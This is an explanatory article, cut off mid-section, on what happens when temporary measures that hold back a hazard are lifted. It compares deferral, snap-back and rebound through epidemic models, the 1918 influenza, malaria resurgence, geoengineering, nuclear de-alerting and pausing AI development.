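# Rebound and snap-back after a hazard-slowing measure is lifted

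## What lifting a hazard-slowing measure can lead to

Sri Lanka cut malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, mainly by spraying houses with insecticide. It stopped spraying in 1964, and in 1969 it had 538,000 cases, according to *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012).

Spraying of this kind is a hazard-slowing measure, which holds back a hazard for a time without removing its cause. Other examples are limits on social contact during an epidemic, reflective particles that would cool the planet while carbon dioxide stayed in the air, technical changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a nuclear missile, and a pause in the development of artificial intelligence. Some of these measures end by plan, others because money, patience or agreement runs out.

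To judge what follows, one has to compare it with the no-measure path, the course the hazard would have taken had nobody used the measure. Four outcomes are possible:

- *Lasting reduction*: the hazard stays down after the measure ends.
- *Deferral*: the hazard follows its old course, shifted later in time.
- *Snap-back*: the hazard returns fast to the level of the no-measure path.
- *Rebound*: the hazard goes above the no-measure path, in peak or in total harm.

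Malaria researchers make a similar distinction. Cohen and colleagues use "resurgence" for a return to the baseline level and reserve "rebound" for a hypothetical overshoot in a population that has lost its immunity. But Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues point out in *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (2022) that "rebound malaria" often means only a return to the old level.

### A worked example

A hazard might stand at 100 units and grow by 10 units a year. If a measure holds it at 100 for five years, then on the day the measure is lifted, the hazard is 50 units below the 150 it would have reached without the measure.

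After the measure is lifted, the hazard may stay at 100. It may resume growing by 10 a year and reach 150 five years late, which is deferral. It may jump to 150 well within a year and then follow the no-measure path, which is snap-back. Or it may jump to 165, which is 15 units worse than without the measure and is called rebound.

The table shows each case for ten years from the start of the measure, assuming that the jumps are immediate and that the rebound keeps the hazard 15 units above the no-measure path. The total is the hazard level summed over time, so a year at 100 adds 100.

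| Course of the hazard | Just after lifting (year 5) | Year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 150 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Lasting reduction | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deferral | 100 | 150 | 1,125 |
| Snap-back | 150 | 200 | 1,375 |
| Rebound | 165 | 215 | 1,450 |

With a snap-back, the hazard never exceeds the level it would have reached without the measure. Its ten-year total is 125 lower, and all of that reduction comes in the five years before the measure is lifted. But the hazard then rises by 50 or more in one year, compared with at most 10 a year without the measure. Anyone who needs time to adjust, such as a hospital hiring nurses or a farmer changing crops, faces at least five years' worth of change within that year.

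Under deferral, the hazard in year 10 is 150, which is 50 units lower than it would have been without the measure, and it stays 50 lower for as long as the growth continues. An observer who compares year 10 only with the level before the measure sees a rise from 100 to 150 and may wrongly conclude that the measure failed.

Nobody observes the no-measure path. A placebo group in a trial comes closest to it, and otherwise researchers rely on models, comparable places or the level before the measure began. The earlier level is the weakest substitute, because the no-measure path may have changed since then. Sri Lanka had 538,000 cases in 1969, far fewer than the 2.8 million in 1946, but better housing and medicine might have lowered the count even without spraying. These two figures alone are therefore not enough to determine which of the four outcomes the country had.

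### Level, speed, peak and total harm

The example contains four ways to gauge the hazard. Level is how high the hazard is on a given date, and speed is how fast that level changes. Peak is the highest level the hazard reaches. Total harm is the harm that accumulates over a stated period.

The speed at which a hazard changes can matter even if the hazard ends up in the same place. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using models of a predator–prey ecosystem, the large-scale ocean circulation and a power grid. The state of such a system is like a ball resting in a valley, with a hill beside it and lower ground beyond. A change in outside conditions slides the whole landscape sideways. If the landscape slides slowly, the ball rolls along with the valley floor, but if it slides fast, the hill passes beneath the ball before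 the ball has moved, and the ball runs down the far side. This can happen even when the fast change is the same size as the slow one and does not reach the critical level at which the valley itself would disappear.

Not every system can tip this way. The shift must carry the hilltop past the ball's old position, and the critical rate differs between systems. For ecosystems, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites several studies in which a system withstood slow change but would have collapsed into another state under fast change. Ritchie and colleagues report that reversing an outside pressure too quickly can itself tip a system, even though the reversal restores conditions that were safe before. How much speed adds to the damage in a real case is often unknown. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, an explainer on solar geoengineering, lists the effect of short-term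 warming rates on societies and ecosystems among its open questions.

Peak harm matters most where capacity is fixed, such as the number of hospital beds. Judging a measure by peak harm can also lead to a very different conclusion from judging it by total harm. In the simulations in *Repeated mass distributions and continuous distribution of long-lasting insecticidal nets*, bed net distribution stops abruptly after 32 years. Malaria then rises above its level before the programme and slowly falls back to it. In one setting with fairly low transmission, the burden of disease was for a time up to three times its earlier level. The peak shows a clear rebound, but it leaves out whatever illness the nets prevented over three decades.

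The measured total harm depends on when counting stops. Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020), in *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, count all infections from the day control begins and divide by the number expected without control. In their models of temporary control, this ratio falls towards zero during control, can rise above one in the outbreak that follows, and gradually returns towards one over the following years. Ending an evaluation before the outbreak will therefore make the control look successful.

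The rebound in the worked example behaves similarly. Holding the hazard at 100 for five years saved 125 units of harm, and an excess of 15 a year cancels that saving in eight years and four months. Counted over ten years, the measure therefore reduces total harm, but over twenty years it adds 100 units. If the excess faded after two years, total harm would never exceed that of the no-measure path, although the hazard would still have reached a higher peak for a while.

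When the hazard is a single catastrophe, total harm is measured as the probability that it happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, adds up the monthly hazard of catastrophe. If the accumulated hazard is H, the probability that the catastrophe has happened is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The paper divides the hazard into "state hazard", which accrues every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and "step hazard", which accrues with every advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard without changing step hazard. During a pause, state hazard continues to accrue but step hazard does not.

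Whether a slower path is more dangerous overall depends on the period being compared. It carries more total danger up to a given level of capability, unless people use the extra months to make the systems safer. But it may carry less up to a given calendar date, because the models in use by then are weaker.

Whether a measure worked depends on the yardstick and the period used to judge it, and the choice of yardstick also affects how the measure should be planned. In *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) modelled a single short restriction that cannot be repeated. To delay infections as long as possible, it should start at the first sign of disease. To keep the peak low, it should start later, once the epidemic is well established. To minimise the total number infected, it should start later still, shortly before the peak would have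 come. In *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*, Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011) found that holding down peak demand on hospitals can lengthen an epidemic and so increase the social and economic cost of the restrictions.

### Why some returns are mild and others sharp

A hazard sometimes stays low after a hazard-slowing measure is lifted, and this outcome most needs explaining because the measure leaves the cause in place. Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *A sticky situation*, found that malaria had resurged in only 4 of 50 countries that had eliminated it, compared with 36 of 49 that had tried and failed. They estimate that transmission potential in the successful countries had fallen at least fifty-fold. Those countries were richer and had less malaria to begin with, so part of the difference may predate the campaigns, although wealth and starting level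 only partly predicted the pattern.

A short intervention alone rarely achieves as much. Smith, Pemberton-Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Resurgence of malaria infection after mass treatment*, simulated adding one round of drug treatment for a whole population to a continuing programme of testing and treatment. The extra round had only a temporary effect in 87 percent of 8,100 comparisons. The hazard stays down only if something else has changed by the time the temporary measure ends.

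A hazard can return sharply after a measure ends for three main reasons: whatever drives the hazard has built up, protection was lost while the measure was in place, or the actors race one another as it is lifted.

An accumulated driver is whatever keeps building while a measure holds the hazard down. Solar geoengineering is the clearest case. Particles high in the atmosphere would mask warming, but they fall out within one to two years, while the carbon dioxide remains. SRM360 describes a scenario in which a large programme stops for good after some decades, and within about ten years temperatures climb most of the way back to where they would have been without the programme. In AI, the driver is computing power. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's supply doubles every six months, so a laboratory that paused for a year would restart with four times as much. The gap between what a paused technology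 can do and what its improved inputs would allow is called overhang.

A driver that would have grown just as much without the measure can produce a snap-back, but it does not by itself produce a rebound. When geoengineering stops, for example, the air holds as much carbon dioxide as it would have without geoengineering, provided that the cooling did not lead anyone to emit more. The hazard can rebound above the no-measure path only if the measure has left something in a worse state than it would otherwise have been.

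Describing lost immunity takes three terms from epidemiology. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The susceptible pool is the share of a population that can still be infected. The product of the two is the average number of people one case infects at that stage of the epidemic without restrictions. When it drops below one, the outbreak shrinks. In the simplest model, that happens when the immune share of the population passes 1 − 1/R0, the herd-immunity threshold. With an R0 of 2.5, the threshold is 60 percent.

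Restrictions lower transmission only while they last. R0 is the same afterwards, so what happens next depends on how many people are still susceptible. With a new disease, the population has little immunity to lose during the restrictions. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, many schools outside Mexico closed after their first observed infection. Di Lauro and colleagues note that when the schools reopened, almost as many people were susceptible as at the start, and that the epidemic that followed was probably much like the one the closures had put off. Deferring an epidemic can still be very useful if a vaccine or a better treatment arrives in the meantime.

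When a disease has long been circulating, infections keep the pool of susceptible people small. If a measure suppresses infections for some years, children grow up without exposure and older people's immunity may wane. The pool is then larger than it would have been without the measure, and when the disease returns, infections can exceed the level they would otherwise have reached. For malaria, where immunity builds gradually through repeated infection, losing immunity can have opposing effects. *Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria* analyses a model in which people without immunity fall ill, seek treatment and so stay infectious for a shorter time. In some places this could keep malaria out after a control programme had ended, but if the disease did return, it could cause more illness than before.

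Institutions can also provide protection. Mauritius stopped regular malaria testing and scaled back mosquito control after it was certified malaria-free, and the disease returned following a natural disaster.

Lifting a measure can start a race even when there is no driver and no protection has been lost. De-alerting means lengthening the time needed to launch nuclear weapons, for instance by storing warheads apart from their missiles. If two rivals have de-alerted and a crisis leads both to reverse it, whichever finishes first would briefly be able to strike an opponent whose weapons are not yet ready, and both sides know this. For this reason, the US government decided against lowering missile alert rates in its 2010 nuclear posture review, citing "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete" (quoted in Brown and Lewis, *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*). This danger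 is, in the review's terms, a loss of crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Never de-alerting is also dangerous, because forces that are always ready to fire can fire on a false alarm. A fair comparison weighs the risk during the hours or days of re-alerting against the years of lower accident risk before them.

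## Why epidemics return when restrictions end

The size of the wave that follows the end of restrictions depends mostly on what share of people can still catch the disease on that day and what share have it. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model relates these shares to the later course of the epidemic. It goes back to work by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, and much of the research on temporary restrictions still starts from it.

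### The model and its peak formula

The model sorts a population into three groups: a share s that is susceptible, a share i that is infected and infectious, and a share r that has recovered and is immune. Three equations describe how people move from one group to the next:

- ds/dt = −β·s·i
- di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i
- dr/dt = γ·i

A new infection requires contact between a susceptible person and an infected one, so new infections occur at a rate proportional to both the susceptible fraction s and the infected fraction i, with transmission rate β. Infected people recover at rate γ, which is 1/7 per day if they stay infectious for a week on average. R0 equals β/γ, so the number of infected people grows while s is above 1/R0 and shrinks once s falls below it.

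Restrictions lower β, and when they end, β returns to its old value. To find the peak that follows, divide the second equation by the first. Time drops out, leaving di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s). Integrating this shows that s + i − ln(s)/R0 stays constant as long as transmission is unrestricted. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R0, and inserting that value gives

peak = s + i − 1/R0 − ln(R0·s)/R0

where s and i are the shares on the day the restrictions end. If s is already below 1/R0 on that day, infections simply fall and there is no new peak. The same constant also determines the total. The epidemic is over when i reaches zero, so the share of people who escape infection is the value of s below 1/R0 at which s − ln(s)/R0 equals the constant.

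An R0 of 2 is a realistic example. *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* cites two estimates for the influenza of 1918, one of about 2 and one between 2 and 3. The formula then gives these results:

| State when restrictions end | Later peak, share infected at once | Share infected over the whole epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| No measure at any time | 15.3% | 79.7% |
| 99% susceptible, almost nobody infected | 14.8% | 79.3% |
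| 80% susceptible, almost nobody infected | 6.5% | 71.4% |
| 60% susceptible, almost nobody infected | 0.9% | 58.8% |
| 60% susceptible, 5% infected | 5.9% | 70.5% |
| 50% susceptible, almost nobody infected | No new peak | 50% |

With no measure, infections begin to fall once half the population has caught the disease. But the number of infectious people is then at its peak, so another 30 percent of the population catches the disease as infections decline. Di Lauro and colleagues call this extra share the overshoot. In this model, most of the infections that a temporary measure can prevent are part of the overshoot.

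If 99 percent of people are still susceptible when the restrictions end, the restrictions have deferred the epidemic, and nearly the same wave arrives later. The delay is somewhat longer than the restrictions because infections have to grow again from a low level. On a given date, infections can be far higher than they would have been without restrictions, since the unrestricted wave may have ended by then. The later wave's peak and total are no higher than those of the unrestricted wave.

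The two rows with 60 percent susceptible differ only in how many people are infected on the day of lifting. The second wave is barely noticeable when almost nobody is infected, but when 5 percent are infected, the peak is more than six times as high and about 12 percent more of the population catches the disease.

### Why the simplest model has no rebound

The peak formula can be applied on any day, including during a measure, to give the peak that would follow if all restrictions ended that day. One might call this the potential peak. Evain and Loeb (2023), in *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology*, multiply this quantity by R0 and compare the result to energy in physics. It stays constant without restrictions, and a measure reduces it, as a brake reduces the energy of a moving bicycle.

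Suppose a measure cuts the reproduction number from R0 to R1. Each day, recoveries reduce s + i by γ·i, but the logarithm in the formula offsets a fraction R1/R0 of that reduction. The potential peak therefore falls by (1 − R1/R0)·γ·i per day. Since R1 is smaller than R0, the potential peak can only fall, so whenever the measure ends, the later peak cannot exceed the one that would have come without it.

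The peak during the measure cannot be higher either, because the share infected on any day is never larger than that day's potential peak. A lower potential peak also means that fewer people are infected in total. Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues (2021), in *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention*, also show that a temporary measure always reduces this total. So a badly planned measure may achieve almost nothing in this model, but it cannot make the epidemic worse. A true rebound needs something the model leaves out, such as births, fading immunity, seasons or a changing virus.

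A temporary measure can also prevent only a limited number of infections. If more than 1/R0 of the population is still susceptible when it ends, and the disease is still present or returns from elsewhere, infections grow again. For an R0 of 2, this means at least half the population must catch the disease in the long run. Evain and Loeb put the largest possible reduction at 29.7 percent of the population, from 79.7 percent infected without the measure to 50 percent with it. For an R0 of 4, the largest reduction is only 23 percent, because the herd-immunity threshold is higher and fewer infections occur beyond it.

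The formula also shows when restrictions can end. If hospitals can cope with at most 5 percent of people infected at once, restrictions can end as soon as the potential peak is below 5 percent. With an R0 of 2 and very few current infections, that happens once about 24 percent of people have had the disease. A second wave follows, but it stays within capacity. Evain and Loeb found that, for a given hospital limit, the final number of people infected is the same whether a plan starts holding infections steady at a low level or a high one, provided the measure ends at the first safe moment. This is because all the plans end at the same potential peak, which alone determines how many people escape infection. Plans that start very early only make the restrictions longer and harsher.

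Applying this condition requires knowing s, i and R0. None of them is known well during a new epidemic, because many infections are mild and testing misses them.

### Why a stricter measure can leave a larger second wave

Over its whole course, a measure lowers the potential peak by (1 − R1/R0) times the share of people who recover while it is in force. The first factor is large for a strict measure. But a strict measure that starts early also prevents infections, so hardly anyone recovers and gains immunity, and the reduction in the potential peak can be tiny.

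Fujiwara and colleagues compared a strict measure, which cuts the reproduction number from 2 to 0.7, with a moderate one, which cuts it to 1.4. Each lasts 60 days, and people are infectious for a week on average. If both start when 0.4 percent of people are infected, about 1 percent of the population recovers during the strict measure and about 19 percent during the moderate one. Infections later peak at about 14.5 percent of the population after the strict measure and 10 percent after the moderate one, both below the 15.3 percent peak with no measure.

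If the timing and length of the restrictions can be chosen freely, the lowest peak in the model comes from a fairly mild measure that lowers the reproduction number to about 1.23. The epidemic then peaks at about 2 percent both during the measure and after it. But the restrictions must last until the slowed epidemic has largely run its course.

This argument for mild measures is not general, because the model assumes that recovery gives complete immunity, people mix at random, no treatment is on its way, and infections never reach exactly zero. Fujiwara and colleagues point out that in a small population without imported cases, a strong early measure might eradicate the disease, which would prevent a second wave.

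### Timing a measure that cannot be repeated

The potential peak explains why Di Lauro and colleagues found that the best date to start restrictions depends on the aim. Restrictions lower this peak at a rate proportional to i, so a day of restrictions lowers it most when many people are infected. On the first day of an epidemic, the same restrictions do little more than delay the epidemic.

*Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention* (Ketcheson, 2020) examines how to minimize total infections, assuming that restrictions must end by a fixed date and have no drawbacks. The best plan is to do nothing until a certain moment and then restrict contact as much as possible. Evain and Loeb add that one continuous measure prevents more infections than several short ones of the same strength and total length, and that it should be in force when the population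 crosses the herd-immunity threshold. The people infected at that point cause the overshoot, so reducing their number then helps most.

Keeping the peak low calls for a different plan. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) derives the best way to use a measure of limited length. The plan is to hold infections level at first, so that people keep gaining immunity steadily, and then stop transmission altogether for the remaining time. Infections peak at the same level twice, once during the measure and once afterwards. If the second peak were lower than the first, an earlier start would have reduced the first, and if it were higher, a later start would have reduced the second. Morris and colleagues conclude that if no second wave follows a short measure, the authorities acted too late. A related problem is to keep infections under a set limit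 at the least cost. *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022) recounts a proof by Miclo, Spiro and Weibull that the best plan in that case is to wait, hold infections at the limit, and then relax, without the final stop in transmission.

Plans that depend on precise timing are fragile. Morris and colleagues modelled an epidemic with an R0 of 3, an infectious period of two weeks and a measure lasting 28 days. If well timed, the measure cuts the peak from about 30 percent of the population to under 15 percent. If it starts a week late, it barely lowers the peak, because the best moment to start falls when infections are growing almost exponentially. Starting a week early also raises the peak well above that minimum, but by less than starting late, and it leaves time to correct the mistake. Morris and colleagues recommend adding a weak, long-lasting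 measure, such as one that cuts transmission by a quarter, because slower growth reduces the harm from bad timing.

Waiting for the ideal moment is therefore risky even under the model's assumptions, and it gives up the delay that an early start would provide. Di Lauro and colleagues found that when a country consists of loosely connected communities with epidemics at different stages, each community should time its own measure, because a common date suits few of them.

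### American cities in 1918

In the autumn of 1918, US cities closed schools, theatres and churches on different dates and reopened them some weeks later. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch studied 17 of these cities. Those that acted early had peak weekly death rates about 50 percent lower than those that acted late or not at all, according to *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007), a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The reduction in total deaths was smaller. Cities that had kept deaths low at first were at greater risk of a large second wave after they relaxed restrictions, and few had kept the restrictions in place for more than six weeks.

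*The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Bootsma and Ferguson, 2007) fits an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities and estimates that the measures lowered total deaths by perhaps 10 to 30 percent, roughly what the SIR model predicts for short measures. San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City did best, cutting transmission by up to 30 to 50 percent. Elsewhere the effect was often very limited because cities introduced the measures too late and lifted them too early.

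Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) collected the largest set of dates for epidemic restrictions in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*. They took the dates from newspapers and health reports in 43 cities and compared them with weekly excess deaths, meaning deaths from influenza and pneumonia above the normal level. In the half of the cities that acted faster, the median first peak was 68 excess deaths per 100,000 people in a week, 46 percent lower than the 126 in the slower half. The median total over 24 weeks was 451 per 100,000 in the faster half, 22 percent lower than the 580 in the slower half. None of the 43 cities had a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force.

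Individual cities fit the pattern less closely. The table uses Markel and colleagues' figures and counts each city's delay from the day its weekly death rate rose above twice the normal level.

| City | Days until the first measure | First peak, weekly excess deaths per 100,000 | Total excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 11 days before | 90 | 452 |
| St. Louis | 1 | 30 | 358 |
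| Albany | 3 | 162 | 553 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 131 | 807 |
| Denver | 9 | 55 | 631 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 15 | 211 |

Denver's first peak was a third of Albany's, but Denver had a second peak after lifting its measures and ended with more deaths in total. Grand Rapids was among the slowest to act and had the fewest deaths of the 43 cities.

The American studies are not independent tests of the theory, because they cover many of the same cities. The 43 cities studied by Markel and colleagues include all 17 studied by Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, and 15 of the 16 studied by Bootsma and Ferguson. Whatever made these cities differ in 1918 therefore affects all the results.

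Cities differed in more than their restrictions. Bootsma and Ferguson found that cities with high death rates in 1917 also tended to have more excess deaths in 1918. The epidemic began around Boston and reached western cities later, which gave them more time to prepare. City governments imposed restrictions as deaths rose and lifted them as deaths fell, so some of the link between restrictions and deaths reflects the effect of deaths on restrictions. People also kept apart on their own when many were dying. Nobody knows how well people followed the official rules, and historians dispute whether New York ever seriously enforced the quarantine it announced.

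Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, tried to isolate the effect of the measures by using each city's distance from Boston to predict how long it restricted contact. In his 45 cities, longer measures clearly lowered the peak relative to the average week, but their effect on total deaths was small and statistically insignificant. Barro offers two explanations: closures of about five weeks were too short, or such measures mostly delay deaths. In the SIR model these explanations are nearly the same, because a short measure that leaves most people susceptible does little more than delay the epidemic.

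Whether the second waves came from a larger susceptible pool is harder to establish. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* reports that American cities with more severe first waves tended to have milder second waves, as expected if the first wave had left fewer people to infect. But Markel and colleagues found no relation between deaths in the autumn and deaths from January to April 1919. Barro also found no sign that cities hit harder in early 1918 fared better in the autumn. The timing of the second peaks, after the measures ended, is better evidence for the theory than their size.

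The measures may also have saved lives in a way the SIR model does not describe. Many victims died of bacterial pneumonia that followed influenza. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* suggests that isolation and closures did more to protect influenza patients from these bacteria than to slow the influenza itself. If so, death counts are a poor measure of how many people had caught the virus and become immune.

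Chapelle (2021), in *The medium-term impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, followed deaths from all causes in 43 cities into the early 1920s and reported a rebound. Before 1918, death rates relative to 1911 were nearly the same in cities that would later have long measures and cities that would have short ones. Afterwards, they averaged 91 percent of the 1911 level where measures had been long and 85 percent where they had been short. Chapelle attributes the gap to the measures leaving people with less immunity to later influenza. But in cities with short measures, the epidemic may have killed more frail people who would otherwise have died over the next few years, which would lower later death rates there even if long measures harmed no one. The gap is a reason to count deaths for longer than one winter, but it does not establish that the measures caused more deaths than they prevented.

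### Sydney in 1919 and places that kept influenza out

Australia kept the pandemic out during 1918 with a strict maritime quarantine. Sydney had its first cases in late January 1919 and responded almost at once by closing schools, theatres and churches and making masks compulsory on public transport. Few people fell ill, the authorities decided the threat had passed, and on 1 March they lifted most of the restrictions. Infections then grew exponentially. After 20 people died on the weekend of 22–23 March, the city reimposed its controls. It lifted them again in mid-May, and by mid-June a second wave was under way.

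Caley, Philp and McCracken (2007), in *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*, reconstructed the reproduction number from daily deaths. They put R0 at about 1.8 and estimated that people cut their infectious contacts by up to 38 percent in the first wave. The city did not reimpose controls in the second wave, but people still cut contacts by up to 24 percent, apparently out of fear. A workplace survey found that 36.6 percent of workers had been ill, compared with the 58.8 percent expected at that R0 if behaviour had not changed.

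The March return is a clear case of deferral. The first restrictions had prevented nearly all infections, so almost everyone who was susceptible in January was still susceptible when the restrictions ended. Over the whole epidemic, however, Sydney did about as well as was possible in the model, where the lowest share of people infected that temporary measures could have achieved was 34.4 percent. Sydney also had two waves of similar size, much like the best plan for a low peak, although nobody had planned this pattern.

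The Sydney evidence covers only one city, and the course of its epidemic without restrictions is a calculated estimate. If some people had far more contacts than others, an unrestricted epidemic would have infected fewer than the estimated 58.8 percent, and the benefit of restrictions would have been smaller. Changes in contact also cannot explain why a larger share of patients died in the second wave. However, different strains are an unlikely cause of the two waves, because the reproduction numbers were nearly the same in both and very few people fell ill twice. Of 814 health workers who caught influenza, four caught it again.

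Australia's delay did not lead to a worse epidemic. About 0.3 percent of its population died of influenza from 1918 to 1920, compared with an average of 1.4 percent in the 48 countries for which Barro cites figures. New Zealand, also in the southern hemisphere, lost 0.7 percent.

In *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025) examined 14 local areas of Alaska that took measures between October 1918 and January 1919, and concluded that the measures had enabled eight of them to avoid the outbreak. Everyone there who had been susceptible still was. But a susceptible population has an epidemic only if someone brings the disease in, and a remote settlement can prevent that far more easily than a city like Denver.

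## How temporary disease control can cause more illness than none

In the basic epidemic model, a temporary measure cannot raise the peak or the total number of infections, but it can raise both in models that include births, seasons or an evolving pathogen.

### Outbreaks after the control of an established disease

The basic model describes one wave of a new disease, but measles, dengue and many other diseases circulate permanently because births keep adding people who have never had them. Hollingsworth and colleagues modelled what happens when a temporary measure against such a disease ends. They looked at measures that lower transmission without making anyone immune, such as spraying insecticide or keeping people apart.

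Their simplest model has a constant population N of one million, of whom S are susceptible and I are infectious:

- dS/dt = μ·(N − S) − β·S·(I + 2)/N
- dI/dt = β·S·(I + 2)/N − (γ + μ)·I

Births and deaths both occur at a rate μ of 1/60 per year. People are infectious for five days on average and then immune for life. The added 2 stands for infectious people elsewhere, who can restart transmission after the disease has almost vanished.

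With an R0 of 5, the disease settles when one fifth of the population is susceptible, because each case then infects one other person. Births add about 16,700 susceptible people a year. About 3,300 susceptible people die of other causes and 13,300 catch the disease, so the number of susceptible people stays the same.

Suppose a measure halves transmission for one year, so that each case infects half a person on average and infections fall almost to zero. Births continue, so the susceptible share of the population grows from 20 to about 21.3 percent. When the measure ends, each case infects slightly more than one person. Infections take some months to build up from almost nothing, and the susceptible share keeps growing in the meantime. A large outbreak then reduces it to below its original 20 percent.

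Hollingsworth and colleagues call their ratio of infections with and without control the relative cumulative incidence (RCI):

RCI(t) = ∫β·S·I dt ÷ ∫β·S_B·I_B dt

Both integrals run from the start of control to date t, and the subscript B marks the simulation without control. In this example the ratio climbs to about 1.4, meaning that about 40 percent more people have caught the disease by then than would have without control. The ratio stays above one for about two years. Hollingsworth and colleagues call this the divorce effect.

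The name plays on the older "honeymoon effect", which McLean and Anderson described for measles vaccination in 1988. When a disease is at its settled level, each case infects just one other person on average, so even a weak measure makes infections collapse. This early success is misleading, because if the measure in the example continued forever, infections would eventually settle at about 10,000 a year, only a quarter below the old level. Infections cannot grow under the measure until the pool reaches 40 percent, which takes about 17 years of births. The outbreaks that follow can exceed the old level even with the measure still in place.

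*A ‘post-honeymoon’ measles epidemic in Burundi* describes small outbreaks and then a large epidemic that followed the introduction of measles vaccination in the Muyinga sector. Reports of chickenpox did not rise at the same time, so a change in reporting is unlikely to explain the increase in measles.

The divorce effect occurs under a wide range of assumptions. For measures that stop transmission completely, Hollingsworth and colleagues found it at every R0 below 20 whenever control lasted less than 20 years. The excess in cumulative infections peaked at 20 to 60 percent. Avoiding the effect took decades of uninterrupted control. It also appeared in models with fading immunity, different age groups, or a growing or shrinking population. It disappeared when infectious visitors were about as numerous as the local cases would normally be, presumably because so many visitors keep the disease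 from dying down.

In a model of a mosquito-borne disease, insecticide cuts the average mosquito's lifespan from ten days to five for one year, and the usual seasonal outbreaks do not occur for two years. In the third year, an outbreak peaks at about eight times the usual seasonal level. The RCI reaches about 1.5 and stays above one until year seven. Hollingsworth and colleagues also cite a far more detailed dengue simulation by Hladish and colleagues, in which infections in some years after spraying ended were four times the number expected without spraying.

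### Three schedules that failed to solve the problem

Hollingsworth and colleagues then asked whether better timing could prevent the excess. They split a year of control into twelve separate months, each cutting transmission of a seasonal disease by 90 percent, and tried three rules for when to use them.

| When a month of control begins | During the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
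| Once a year, when transmission is highest | No outbreak in the first year, then growing seasonal outbreaks | A large outbreak that takes the RCI above one |
| Whenever 200 people per million are infectious | Fewer infections, but all twelve months used up within four years | An even larger outbreak and a higher RCI |
| On the date that keeps the later RCI lowest | Large outbreaks every year | Almost no excess |

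The last rule nearly removed the divorce effect, but only by giving up most of the benefit. After three months of control in quick succession, it scheduled the rest just after the peak of an outbreak, when control reduces transmission least. Few people escaped infection, so few were left to catch the disease later.

These results do not cover every way of ending control. Each month of control ended abruptly, and no vaccine became available. Relaxing a measure over several years might let infections return to their old level without a large outbreak, but none of the three schedules included this.

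### Why the excess fades, and why vaccines avoid it

In this model, everyone born either catches the disease, dies without catching it, or remains susceptible. Deaths differ little between the simulations with and without control, so the number of extra infections by any date is roughly the shortfall in susceptible people compared with the simulation without control.

After the outbreak, the RCI drifts back to one for two reasons. First, the outbreak leaves the susceptible pool unusually small, so infections stay below their normal level while births refill it, which removes the excess in cumulative infections. Second, the total without control grows by 13,300 infections every year, so any remaining difference becomes a smaller share of it. Further outbreaks push the RCI above one again, but they become smaller.

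Over several decades, a year of control in this model makes little difference to how many people catch the disease. The damage comes from the higher peak in cases, which can overwhelm hospitals.

Vaccination affects total illness differently from other temporary controls because it lets people become immune without falling ill. Hollingsworth and colleagues simulated vaccinating half of all newborns for one year. In the simulation, later outbreaks rose above the usual level, but cumulative infections never exceeded the total without vaccination.

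The same substitution occurs in a new epidemic. *Threshold Dynamics and Integrated Control of Cholera Transmission with Sanitation and Vaccination* (2025) simulates a cholera outbreak in which vaccination starts at once. At every vaccination rate, infections begin to slow after about three weeks because too few susceptible people remain by then. At the fastest rate, 73 percent of the immunity comes from the vaccine rather than from infection, and cumulative infections are 73 percent lower.

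Vaccines whose protection fades can cause a higher later peak. Castioni, Gómez and colleagues simulated a single campaign with enough doses for 30 percent of the population in *Rebound in epidemic control* (2024). If the campaign began around the epidemic's first peak, the next peak was higher than without vaccination, no matter how quickly people received the doses. The campaign had kept infections low, so fewer people had recent immunity from infection, and the vaccinated then lost their protection at around the same time. More doses still reduced total infections, even though they could make the later peak worse.

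### Moving a wave into a worse season

The proof that the basic model has no rebound assumes that transmission returns to a constant value when restrictions end. But many respiratory infections spread faster in winter, so a measure can shift infections from a season when the disease spreads slowly to one when it spreads fast.

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Kissler, Tedijanto and colleagues simulated temporary social distancing in a temperate country (*Projecting the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 through the postpandemic period*, 2020). In the simulation, the epidemic takes hold on 11 March and social distancing starts two weeks later. The distancing lasts between 4 and 20 weeks and cuts the reproduction number by up to 60 percent.

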